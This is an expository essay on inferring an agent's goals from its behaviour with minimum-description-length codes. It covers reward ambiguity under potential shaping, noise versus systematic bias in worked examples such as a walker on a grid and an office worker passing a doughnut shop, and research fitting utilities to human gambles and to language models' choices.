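With more than one step, there are further ways to change the rewards without changing behavior. The best known is potential shaping. We pick any number Φ(s) for each cell s and change the reward for going from s to s′ to

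r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. In effect, the walker gets a bonus on entering a cell and pays it back on leaving. The bonuses cancel along the way, so the total for every route from a given starting cell changes by the same amount, and the walker has no reason to change its route.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a Boltzmann-rational policy with a known β determines the reward up to potential shaping and one other change. The second change shifts reward among a move's possible results without changing the move's average reward. It also allows any reward for transitions that can never happen.

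On a 15-by-15 grid, most of a reward table is redundant. A table with a reward for every cell, move and next cell has 225 × 4 × 225 = 202,500 entries. Only the average reward for each move in each cell can matter, which leaves 900 numbers. Shaping makes another 225 redundant, so 675 remain. Counting probabilities, as Rawat and Rust (2026) do in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same number, because a policy has three free probabilities in each of the 225 cells and the fourth must bring the sum to 1. More data can't reduce the ambiguity further. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving that two rewards for cells and moves that produce the same choice probabilities always differ by a shaping term.

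The observer can remove the redundancy by convention. Economists often fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each state, for example by setting the reward for moving left to 0. The other rewards then have unique values. Rawat and Rust warn that this convention is "far from innocuous". If the anchor values are wrong, the model still fits the observed behavior perfectly but may predict the wrong behavior once the environment changes. They also note that using the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward always gives a perfect fit but merely restates the policy.

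Equivalent rewards all leave the same residual errors, so the shortest two-part code uses the reward with the shortest goal term. For example, "1 for reaching red and 0 for everything else" is shorter than a shaped version with a separate bonus for each of 225 cells. The shorter reward is often the sensible choice, but the preference comes entirely from the observer's language, since the walker's behavior gives no reason to favor either one. To get evidence, the observer would need to see the walker in another environment. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transition rules can determine the rewards up to a constant.

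### Stakes and noise

The tradeoff between reward scale and β matters most for dividing behavior into a goal and deviations. The ten sunny choices could come from a careful walker that mildly prefers shade or a careless one that strongly prefers it. These two walkers have different goals and planners but choose with the same probabilities.

In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) study this problem in zero-sum games. They write the noise as a temperature, 1/β, and find the same tradeoff. They first estimate the ratio of rewards to temperature, then set the overall size of the reward parameters to an agreed value, which also fixes the temperature.

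The agreed value has little effect on comparisons between rewards. In one test, Virk and colleagues gave their method values from a tenth to ten times the true size. The estimated temperature was off by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the reward parameters stayed accurate. A code can therefore reasonably fix the scale and use no bits to encode it, as long as nobody later treats the resulting β as a measurement of the agent's rationality.

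If β is known, noise in an agent's choices makes it easier to infer the reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that Boltzmann noise reveals how much better one option is than another, while noiseless choices reveal only which is better. With β = 1, choosing shade 90% of the time means that shade is worth about 2.2 units more than sun. A perfect chooser would take the shaded branch every time, whether the difference was 2 units or 200.

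Most Bayesian methods for inferring rewards require the designer to supply β, the demonstrator's assumed level of rationality, and a wrong value can distort the inferred reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in grid worlds, with four levels of rationality from random to optimal. With few demonstrations, the method worked best when the assumed rationality was lower than the demonstrator's actual rationality. Slightly underestimating rationality did less harm than overestimating it.

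With few demonstrations, the method learned best when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the real one. Slightly underestimating rationality also did less harm than overestimating it.

### What redundancy does to the rule

The (k/2) log2 n rule gives 10.0 bits at n = 100 when applied to all three numbers at the fork. The choices depend only on θ, for which the rule gives 3.3 bits. The rule fails for the three-number version because different settings give the same probabilities, so the model is no longer regular.

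*Compressibility Measures Complexity* corrects the rule by combining MDL with singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that deals with such models. Its main theorem concerns redundancy, the extra length compared with a code that uses the true probabilities. For data from a source that the model can represent, and under some technical conditions, there is a two-part code with redundancy

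λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The learning coefficient λ replaces k/2, and the multiplicity m is usually 1.

The code assigns codewords to behaviors instead of parameter settings. For each behavior on a suitable grid, we measure the volume of parameter settings that come within a tolerance ε of it, where ε is the extra codelength per observation. A behavior that takes up a large share of the parameter space gets a short codeword. With n observations, the best tolerance is proportional to 1/n. In a regular model with k parameters, the matching settings form an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(k/2) and the exponent λ is k/2. If we can move in some direction without changing behavior, the ellipsoid's width in that direction doesn't shrink with ε, and λ falls by ½.

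The three-number fork has two such directions, so λ is ½, as it should be for a single parameter. For the 900 rewards on the grid, with a planner that uses the soft version of Q, λ is 675/2 instead of 900/2, which saves about 1,500 bits over 10,000 steps.

The correction also depends on the walker. Suppose it moves completely at random, and the code includes β as well as the 900 rewards. We could explain the random moves by setting all 675 meaningful reward differences to zero, but it is enough to set β to zero, after which the rewards can be anything. Only one number needs to be precise, so λ drops to ½. At 10,000 steps the leading term is then about 7 bits, compared with about 4,500 for a walker with definite preferences. (Virk and colleagues likewise have to exclude uniformly random play, because it reveals nothing about the temperature.)

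These differences become very large for models with many parameters. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips using 360 million parameters. If we count each trip as one observation, the ordinary rule gives 4.8 billion bits for the parameters, or about 44 bits per trip. Even apart from redundancy, the rule is unreliable here, because Grünwald notes that the approximation behind it generally requires far fewer parameters than observations.

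*Compressibility Measures Complexity* also tests the corrected theory on Pythia, a family of open language models. The researchers rounded the weights to ever coarser grids until the prediction error rose by a set amount. For models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of grid values needed rose roughly linearly with an estimate of λ over much of training. This supports the idea that λ governs how precisely one must write the weights, though the estimates of λ are sensitive to the settings used to compute them.

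A good code doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the short description. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* constructs codes for Transformers, the networks behind most language models. As the networks grow, the shortest total length under these codes approaches the best possible, up to a constant. On a small algorithmic task, one of the codes favored a simple solution that the researchers had built by hand, but standard training from a random start failed to find a solution that simple.

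### Getting the goal back out

Refined codes are shorter and less arbitrary than crude ones, but they don't include a goal. The crude record of the fork includes a statement about the walker, "chooses shade 90% of the time". The NML record is a single 50.6-bit codeword for the whole sequence of choices, so an observer who wants to know what the walker likes has to work it out afterwards.

The amount of structure is easy to recover. Grünwald treats the 3.7 bits of regret as the structure in the data, as seen through the model, and the other 46.9 bits as noise. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, extend this reading to neural networks with prequential codes. The sender transmits only the training labels, and the receiver reproduces the network by repeating the training, so the weights are never sent. They prove that when a network fits its training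 data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of the trained parameters, for a code based on how the training procedure distributes them. This limit concerns the amount the network learned and does not identify the content.

To recover the parameter itself, the observer can compute a posterior, which gives the probability of each value after seeing the data. With equal prior weight on every p, there is a 95% chance that θ lies between about 1.6 and 2.8. This range is more informative than the crude grid's single value of 2.5 because it also shows how uncertain the estimate is. An observer who needs a single value can report the most probable one or an average, but those can differ, and the most probable value depends on whether we work with p or θ.

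Observing more behavior doesn't change the relative odds of settings that produce the same behavior. If "mild preference, careful walker" and "strong preference, careless walker" give the same θ, their posterior odds equal the observer's prior odds, however often the walker passes the fork. More data will sharpen the estimate of θ, but any division of θ into a reward difference and a level of rationality comes from the observer's assumptions.

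## Is a repeated mistake counted as a preference or as an error?

A mistake that recurs in the same situation can leave an observer unsure what an agent prefers, whereas random noise in the agent's choices leaves the observer unsure how strong a preference is.

An office worker says she prefers a vegetarian café for lunch. On 50 trips she starts from the office, and after nine steps her route to the café passes the door of a doughnut shop. She goes in on 45 of these trips. On another 50 trips she starts from the library, where the café and the shop are equally far away in opposite directions, and she walks to the café every time. We record ten steps of each trip, and at each step she has four possible moves, one of which is the best move toward the café. Of the 1,000 recorded steps, only the 45 into the doughnut shop depart from the route to the café.

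### Three places for one habit

The observer can treat each visit as a separate mistake and list all 45 as residual errors. Alternatively, the observer can add to the goal a taste for treats that she passes on the way. A plain taste for doughnuts would not fit, because she ignores the shop when she starts from the library. Or the observer can add impatience to the planner, so that she sets out intending to reach the café but drops the plan at the shop door.

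The usual model of such impatience is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets the strength of the effect. Suppose k is 1, the café is worth 15 to her and the doughnuts are worth 10. From the office, the café is 14 steps away and counts for 15/15 = 1, while the doughnuts are 10 steps away and count for 10/11 = 0.91, so she heads for the café. At the door, the doughnuts are 1 step away and count for 10/2 = 5, while the café is 5 steps away and counts for 15/6 = 2.5, so she now prefers the doughnuts. An ordinary discount factor shrinks a reward by the same proportion at every step, so her ranking of the two would never change along the way.

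To count the bits, we give the language sixteen ready-made tastes and sixteen ready-made biases, coded like the walker's route preferences (one bit for no entry, five for an entry). The three records then compare as follows (without the rule for finding routes):

| How the record treats the visits | Goal | Planner | Errors | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh slips | 3 | 1 | 342.0 | 346.0 |
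| A taste for treats on the way | 7 | 1 | 60.8 | 68.8 |
| Impatience | 3 | 5 | 60.8 | 68.8 |

Encoding the visits as slips takes 6.8 bits for every trip past the shop. If a rule predicts the visits, only the five trips on which she didn't stop at the shop are errors, and the encoding takes 1.2 bits per trip. The rule saves 5.6 bits per trip, so a four-bit entry for it shortens the total message from the first trip, while a rule that the sender had to spell out in 30 bits would need six trips.

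Compression therefore shows that the visits are systematic, but not whether she likes treats or is impatient, because both rules predict the same steps and each saves 277 bits. If the language had no word for impatience and the sender needed 30 bits to spell it out, the impatience rule would still save 251 bits. The description that uses a taste for treats would then be 26 bits shorter, but only because of the language's vocabulary. Yet a guide who thinks she enjoys treats would lead her past the shop, while one who thinks she is impatient would choose another street.

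### How a mistake becomes a false preference

Many methods for inferring rewards allow only random noise in the planner. A Boltzmann-rational agent never favors a worse option over a better one, so if she values the café more, the model cannot give her more than a 50% chance of entering the shop on any trip, whatever β is. The best fit with that preference sets β to zero and uses 1 bit for each of the 50 choices at the door. A model in which she prefers doughnuts encodes the same 50 choices in 23.4 bits. Over 500 trips at the same rate, the gap would grow from about 27 bits to 266. If she is right about what she prefers, more data would make the observer more confident in the mistaken conclusion that she prefers doughnuts.

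*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what this person values.

Armstrong considers bias a harder problem than noise for a related reason. An observer can describe random noise by its size alone and average it out over many choices, but a bias has a pattern, and leaving that pattern out makes the fit steadily worse.

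Anchoring is an example. In a classic experiment, students said whether they would buy a product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then how much they would pay. The irrelevant digits strongly affected their answers. Say a keyboard is worth $25 to each student, give or take $5 of noise, and hearing a number moves the offer a quarter of the way toward it. Treating that shift as more noise adds about 2.6 bits per answer on average, so a 30-bit rule for anchoring shortens the total description after a dozen answers. But the rule could describe a biased planner with a simple reward, or a rational planner with a reward that depends on the last number heard. The two descriptions fit equally well and are about equally long. Giving bits in the goal more weight would assign anchoring to the planner, but it would also classify people's complicated tastes in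 food and music as biases.

### Inferring the bias along with the preference

Evans and colleagues let the observer infer preferences, beliefs and biases together. Their agents walk around a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Some agents discount hyperbolically. Of these, the naive ones expect to keep to their present plan, while the sophisticated ones correctly predict that they will give in to temptation.

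In one scenario, Alice takes the shortest path to the café but turns off into the second doughnut shop, although the first was closer to where she started. Her path is inefficient whichever food she prefers, unless she has a reason to prefer the second shop. Beth, who has similar preferences, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids it.

The researchers gave equal prior weight, within limits, to all values of the restaurants' utilities and of the agent's beliefs, discounting and noise. They then computed how probable each combination was given the observed moves. Alice took her path either because her choices were very noisy or because she was naive. If she was naive, she valued the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts. Beth's path also fits someone who wanted noodles and did not know that the noodle shop was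 closed.

The most interesting test used three trips by one agent, who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The full model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% agreed, give or take 7 percentage points. This is weak evidence for a hidden preference, because a probability of 0.59 is a lead of only about half a bit and the human result is compatible with an even split.

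People did recognize the biases. In an experiment with 120 participants, some saw Alice's path and others saw Beth's, after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. When other participants wrote their own explanations without seeing the earlier trips, they mentioned false beliefs and preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked false beliefs and preferences above temptation, because impatience explains these paths only for a narrow range of utilities.

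The model's agreement with human judges shows that it interprets behavior much as people do, but people can be wrong about each other, and Evans and colleagues call for other standards. The model could also attribute the habit to the planner only because the researchers had included hyperbolic discounting among the possible planners. They had not included a taste for treats along the way among the possible goals.

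A bias can even make the goal easier to infer if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a situation with a hole and two rewards. A rational agent moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards from its choice. An overly optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which lets the observer tell which one it is.

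### Learning the planner from examples

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data because nobody has a complete list of human biases. They warn that a wrong guess about the bias can do harm. For example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

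Their planner was a neural network that, without further assumptions, could learn any mapping from rewards to policies. It could ignore the reward and always return the observed policy, which would fit every reward equally well. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that the agent plans in the same way on similar tasks. That assumption still doesn't distinguish an agent that maximizes a reward from one that minimizes its negative, so they added one of two others. One is that the observer knows the reward for some of the tasks and learns the planner from those. The other is that the agent is close to optimal, so training starts from a network that imitates an optimal agent.

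The tests of both versions used simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids. The agents were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident planners, or naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The score was the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner could earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

| Planner used to infer the reward | Average score over the twelve agents |
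|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann-rational agent | 79.7% |
| Learned, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting close to optimal | 85.0–86.4%, depending on the training schedule |
| Learned, without that start | −3.9% to 2.6% |
| Exact calculation for a near-optimal agent | 71.9% |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. But for an optimal agent, the exact calculation scored 98.1%, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate network was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That conclusion fits the agents without noise, since the exact calculation did well on them even when they were biased. For the plain Boltzmann agent, the exact calculation scored only 8.7%, which is why its average is so low.

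Shah and colleagues' second measure is more relevant to the doughnuts. They moved the walls and tested how well each combination of planner and reward predicted the agent's next moves. For the optimal agent, a network that learned planner and reward together without the near-optimal start predicted 72.4% of moves, the best result, although its inferred reward scored only 2.6%. The exact calculation predicted 25.7% of moves, while its inferred reward scored 98.1%. High accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good. A description can therefore predict behavior well, even on a new map, and still get the goal almost entirely wrong.

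### When the assumed planner is wrong

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong an assumed planner can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading, for the standard planners and with unlimited data. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, any deviation can make the inferred reward misleading. If the observer assumes a Boltzmann planner, the inferred reward has the right best policies exactly when the agent's best actions are also its most probable ones in every situation. By that test, the office worker could go into the doughnut shop on 24 of 50 trips without misleading the observer, but not on 45.

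Ranking all policies correctly is harder than identifying only the best ones. For the full ranking, the Boltzmann planner is robust only to a wrong value of β.

A wrong discount factor is a more serious problem. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies identically. They proved that if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions change the world, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. At that distance, two rewards have almost nothing to do with each other.

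Potential shaping, which gives the walker a bonus for entering a cell and a deduction for leaving it, explains why. With a discount factor of 0.90 and a potential of 1,000 on one cell, the walker gains 900 on entering and loses 1,000 on leaving, which has no effect on behavior. If the discount factor is really 0.91, the bonus would have to be 910 to have no effect, so the same reward acts as a penalty of 10 for every visit to that cell. This penalty outweighs a reward of 1 for reaching the red marker.

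They also proved that tiny changes in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred goal. For example, an agent that slightly prefers shade and one that slightly prefers sun both choose almost evenly between the two, although their goals are opposite.

These are worst cases, and a two-part code would rarely select a reward with a pointless bonus of 1,000. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the allowed rewards can remove some of these problems. For example, if only one move from one cell to another earns a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But the limit helps only if the agent's true reward is among those allowed. In 2024 they left open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting, the bias in the doughnut example.

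### How economists separate mistakes from preferences

Economists traditionally infer preferences from choices, on the assumption that people choose what is best for them. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, argue that choices can reveal mistakes as well. Their method starts with a situation where the preference is obvious, usually because people want more money, so that a bet shows what someone believes. The economist then compares the belief with the facts. If it is wrong, the economist looks for a general theory of the mistake and uses it to interpret choices where the preference is less obvious.

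In their main example, someone watches a fair coin land heads six times. She can bet on heads, which gives her a 55% chance of winning a dollar if heads comes up, or on tails, which gives her only a 45% chance if tails comes up. She picks tails. Unless she values money differently depending on the coin, she must think that tails is more than 55% likely, which is the gambler's fallacy that tails is "due". Suppose she also chooses to get blueberries if tails comes up and huckleberries if heads does, rather than the reverse. Because we know she wrongly thinks tails is more likely, we can infer that she prefers blueberries.

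Kőszegi and Rabin apply the same idea to self-control. A person bets a small sum that she will exercise, always watches television instead, and would commit herself to exercise if she could. The office worker might likewise bet each morning that she will eat at the café. But she walks past the shop on five trips in fifty, so she could be betting to give herself a reason to keep walking. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that they have found no way to elicit beliefs when the later choice is uncertain like this.

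Knowing that someone made a mistake does not always reveal their goal. One example is a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anesthetics and then asks for them during labor. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she had underestimated the pain, but her earlier plan is the better guide if she lacked self-control. Similarly, the office worker may have underestimated how hungry she would be, in which case the doughnuts were the right choice. An observer who attributes a habit to the planner instead of the goal must therefore still decide which bias it reflects.

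In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin accept that a fully rational model with strange enough preferences can reproduce any theory of mistakes. They prefer the theory of mistakes when it gives guidance in advance and applies to many situations.

This preference can also be expressed in bits. If impatience takes 30 bits to describe and each separate taste takes four, a taste for doughnuts is the shorter explanation if eating doughnuts is the only habit to explain. If impatience also explains missed exercise, late reports and five other habits, separate tastes for all eight habits take 32 bits, and impatience becomes the shorter explanation. This favors a general bias over many separate tastes. It gives less reason to prefer the bias to one general taste for whatever comes soonest, which may be just as short to describe.

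### Is there a rational person inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to any attempt to recover the preferences people would have if they made no mistakes. They argue that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how the inner agent's own psychology works.

Their examples show that an inconsistency does not reveal which choice was wrong. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. In another, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, even though the delivery time was the same. The time of day when they chose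 seems a poor reason to want a Mars bar a week later, but that does not make a healthy snack such as an apple the rational choice.

A two-part code could set the mug's value at $3.12 in the goal and have the planner overvalue what a person already owns, or set it at $7.12 and have the planner undervalue what a person does not yet own. The two codes are about the same length. Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are clearly errors, such as paying more than necessary for exactly the same energy supply. An observer can rank those options by price without considering the person's psychology.

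Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, agrees that the inner agent is implausible but offers a better reading of the project. The corrected preferences could be those people ought to have, given what they care about, even if no inner agent already holds them. She argues that this reading still fails for people whose attitudes are vague.

In one of Thoma's examples, a person compares three flats that differ in size, commute and distance from nature. The person prefers D to C, E to D, and C to E. Any goal that ranks the flats makes at least one of these choices an error. Three rankings each make only one choice an error, and it is a different choice in each. If the person has never settled how much a garden is worth in commuting time, there may be no fact about which ranking is right. Thoma recommends measures of welfare that leave such cases undetermined, or an openly objective standard.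 A code that always assigns one precise reward can therefore be more specific than the facts about the person.

### What evidence could place the rule?

Explanations that fit the same past behavior can predict different behavior in a new situation. If a longer route opens that avoids the doughnut shop, a sophisticated impatient person, who expects to give in to temptation, may take it, while a person who enjoys treats on the way has no reason to. A detour would be evidence of impatience unless she likes a longer walk, one of the explanations Evans and colleagues offered their participants. Staying on the old route would show little, because a naive impatient person, who doesn't expect to give in, could stay on it too. The test also works only if her goal and planner are the same on both routes.

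Decisions made under uncertainty can be especially informative about preferences. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Every sensible doctor makes the same choice when the diagnosis is certain, but when it is uncertain, the probability at which the doctor starts treating reveals how bad the doctor considers a missed heart attack compared with unnecessary treatment. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can sometimes recover this tradeoff even if the doctor ignores some of the evidence. To do so, the observer must know how likely each diagnosis is and have a suitable set of decision rules that the doctor might be using.

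New information helps when the mistake comes from a false belief. If Beth was heading for noodles, telling her the noodle shop is closed should change her route. We could tell the office worker that she has gone into the doughnut shop on 45 of 50 trips. If she then avoids that street, she was probably naive about her impatience. This inference assumes that she believes the information and that it changes her expectations but not what she wants.

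An observer can sometimes separate a person's goals from their false beliefs without correcting those beliefs. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) describe a person who judges short stretches of a robot's path toward a treasure. The person wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, and so prefers a path to the left. An observer who assumes the person's beliefs are correct would infer a large reward at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each stretch by the reward earned along it plus the value the person expects afterwards. The false belief then affects only the expected value, and the observer can recover the right reward. Their proof assumes that a reward function can express the person's preferences, and that the person compares the stretches by imagining one consistent way the future will unfold.

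*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) describes an experiment in which participants first reported which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with payments that encouraged honest answers. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that broke those rules. Many wanted to follow the standard rules and revised their choices to fit. Such a revision is better evidence of a mistake than inconsistency alone, because the participant endorsed the rule and picked which choice to change.

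Inferring goals from such revisions assumes that a person's considered judgment has more authority than the original choice. The office worker could look over her 100 lunches and decide that she should have gone to the café every time. But if her attitude to doughnuts was vague, as Thoma thinks many attitudes are, this decision may settle a question that had no answer before. It would then be good evidence of what she prefers from now on, but not of what she preferred on those 45 trips.

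## What happens when goals and errors are fitted to real choices?

We designed the example so that the office worker's visits to the doughnut shop followed a rule. With real choices, nobody knows beforehand how much of the behavior follows a rule, and the share that appears to follow one often grows as researchers collect more data.

### Thousands of gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) recorded people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 different problems. Each gamble was a list of payoffs and their probabilities. They then tried to predict how likely people were to choose each gamble.

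Their simplest models of human choice follow expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is

V = Σ u(x) p

where x is a payoff, p is its probability and u(x) is how much the person values it. People choose a gamble with probability proportional to exp(ηV), which is the Boltzmann formula with η in place of β. The goal is the curve u, the planner is rational apart from noise, and the residual errors are whatever the formula fails to predict. Prospect theory adds a second curve for the way people distort probabilities, which is a bias in the planner. In both cases, Peterson and colleagues let neural networks learn the best curves. They also trained an unconstrained network, which takes all the numbers in both gambles and predicts the choice without separating a goal from a planner.

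The table shows how often each model predicted the gamble that most people chose. The last column converts this rate into bits, treating every wrong prediction as equally surprising and excluding the bits needed to describe the model.

| Model | Majority choices predicted | Bits per 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain list) | – | 1,000 |
| Expected utility | 81.41% | 693 |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% | 673 |
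| Mixture of theories (explained below) | 84.15% | 631 |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% | 615 |

An observer who used only expected utility to explain the choices would count 18.6% of the majority choices as errors. The unconstrained network's error rate is nearly a fifth lower, so at least that share of the apparent errors was predictable.

The network may not give a shorter record once the record includes a description of the network. Over all 9,831 problems, it saves about 770 bits compared with expected utility. At ½ log2 n bits per parameter, that is enough to encode about 116 extra parameters, and neural networks usually have far more. A prequential code avoids listing the parameters, but the network's poor early predictions lengthen the record. Peterson and colleagues saw the same tradeoff. Theories devised by people predicted better than learned models when the data sets were as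 small as those in earlier experiments, but the learned models overtook them as the data grew. The researchers suggest that a shortage of data may have kept psychological theories simple.

A network can also start from an existing theory. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive model priors for predicting human decisions*, first trained networks on choices generated by psychological theories and then on small sets of human choices. This improved on the best earlier predictions for two benchmark data sets. In terms of codes, the sender and receiver already share the theory, so the message only has to encode the corrections to it.

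The largest improvement in the 2021 results came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. To make this dependence easier to interpret, Peterson and colleagues built a model called the "mixture of theories". It has two utility curves, one giving extra weight to losses, and two probability curves. The model blends these curves according to features of the problem, such as the best and worst payoffs. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model uses a fixed probability that people pick the worse one instead of using the curves.

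We could say that the goal changes with the alternatives, so that how much people want $10 depends on what else they could win. We could also say that people have one fixed utility curve and a planner that distorts it differently in each problem. Both descriptions make the same predictions, so the 9,831 problems show that the effect is systematic but not whether it belongs in the goal or the planner.

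The remaining 15% of errors may not be noise either. Most of these results describe groups, and a group in which 60% of people always take the first gamble looks the same as one in which everybody takes it 60% of the time. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture model to individual participants, its average squared error on new decisions was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard formula from prospect theory.

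The pattern also holds when choices depend on what other people will do. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) analyzed over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games. A neural network again predicted people's choices more accurately than the leading theories.

### Errors or changes of strategy?

People often choose differently when they face the same question twice. An observer can treat this as one strategy with errors or as switching between several strategies. In *A shift in strategy or “error”?*, Davis-Stober and Brown (2011) select the strategy and the noise model together. They compare three kinds of description for each person: one strategy with an error rate of at most 3%, one strategy with an error rate of at most 20%, and random switching between strategies with no errors.

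They score the descriptions with NML, which penalizes a model for all the other data it could have fitted equally well. Each of the two error models has a single adjustable error rate, so a penalty that only counts parameters would treat them as equally complex, even though the 20% limit allows many more patterns of choice.

In one of their simulated cases, the data favor switching between strategies. A person splits 16 to 14 on one type of question but gives the same answer all 30 times on another. A constant error rate would spread the inconsistency over both types. Switching between two strategies that disagree only about the first type gives a description 15.6 bits shorter than the best one with errors.

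Davis-Stober and Brown then reanalyzed a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. Eight people chose 20 times between each pair of five gambles, which ranged from A, a 7/24 chance of $5.00, to E, an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Tversky expected people to take the larger payoff when the chances were similar and the better chance when the chances were far apart. Someone who does this can prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, yet prefer E to A. For six of the eight people, the best description was random switching between "take the better chance" and "take the larger payoff". For the other two, the circular strategy with up to 20% errors scored best, beating switching by about 35 and 21 bits.

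However, those two strategies rank the five gambles in opposite orders, so they disagree about every pair. Someone who switches to the larger payoff on 35% of trials has the same choice probabilities as someone who always aims for the better chance and errs 35% of the time. The switching model scored better for the six people only because the error models limited the error rate to 20%. With a limit of 50%, the error description would be about one bit shorter than the switching one, because it covers half the range of probabilities. The researchers' preset limit therefore determined whether the choices counted as errors or as changes of strategy. It also put the circular strategy at a disadvantage, which weakens their conclusion that there is relatively little evidence for circular preferences.

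An observer can also mistake a varying error rate for a change of strategy. Suppose someone gets 5% of easy questions and 40% of close ones wrong. Over 100 questions of each kind, a description with two error rates is about 25 bits shorter than one with a single rate, even though the person uses the same strategy throughout.

### Habit and control

So far an observer has been compressing someone else's behavior. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, instead model agents that benefit from compressing their own. Each simulated agent has a simple default policy, π₀, and a more flexible control policy, π, which makes the final choice. Training maximizes

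expected reward − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

where L(π₀) measures the complexity of the default policy, L(π | π₀) is the number of bits needed to correct it, and λ sets how much those bits matter.

The researchers applied this to the Stroop task, in which people see a color word such as RED printed in blue and have to name the ink color. The default policy learned to read the word, which was the more common task in training, and the control policy learned to override that habit. If the default policy reads the word 90% of the time and the control policy names the ink color 95% of the time, overriding the habit takes about 2.9 bits. The simulated agents were slowest on these conflicting trials, as people are, and preferred versions of the task with fewer such trials.

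This formula resembles the two-part code for behavior, but it separates habit from control rather than a goal from errors. The goal is in the reward term, outside the brackets. In the Stroop task, the correct answer deviates from the default and so incurs a larger penalty in the formula, while following the default would be a mistake.

In another simulation, an agent learned to press a lever for a reward, then began receiving the reward whether or not it pressed. The longer the original training had lasted, the longer the agent kept pressing, as animals do. An observer who allows only a goal and random noise would conclude that the agent values pressing the lever. An observer who includes a default policy in the planner can explain the same presses as a habit left over from when the reward depended on pressing.

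Moskovitz and colleagues compared these patterns with published findings on people and animals, but did not fit the agents to individual choices. The results show that one principle can produce many known features of habit, but they don't measure how many bits of any real person's behavior are habitual. In a task often used to separate habit from planning, the agents showed a clean division only under carefully chosen settings, and much of the range the researchers explored produced mixtures of the two.

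### Do language models have utilities?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted goals to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each model saw two descriptions at a time and had to answer "A" or "B".

The fitted description gives every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The language model prefers x to y with probability

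P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal random number falls below z. The averages are the goal, and the planner draws a utility for each option and takes the higher one. The variances describe the noise in those draws, so inconsistent answers need not count against the goal.

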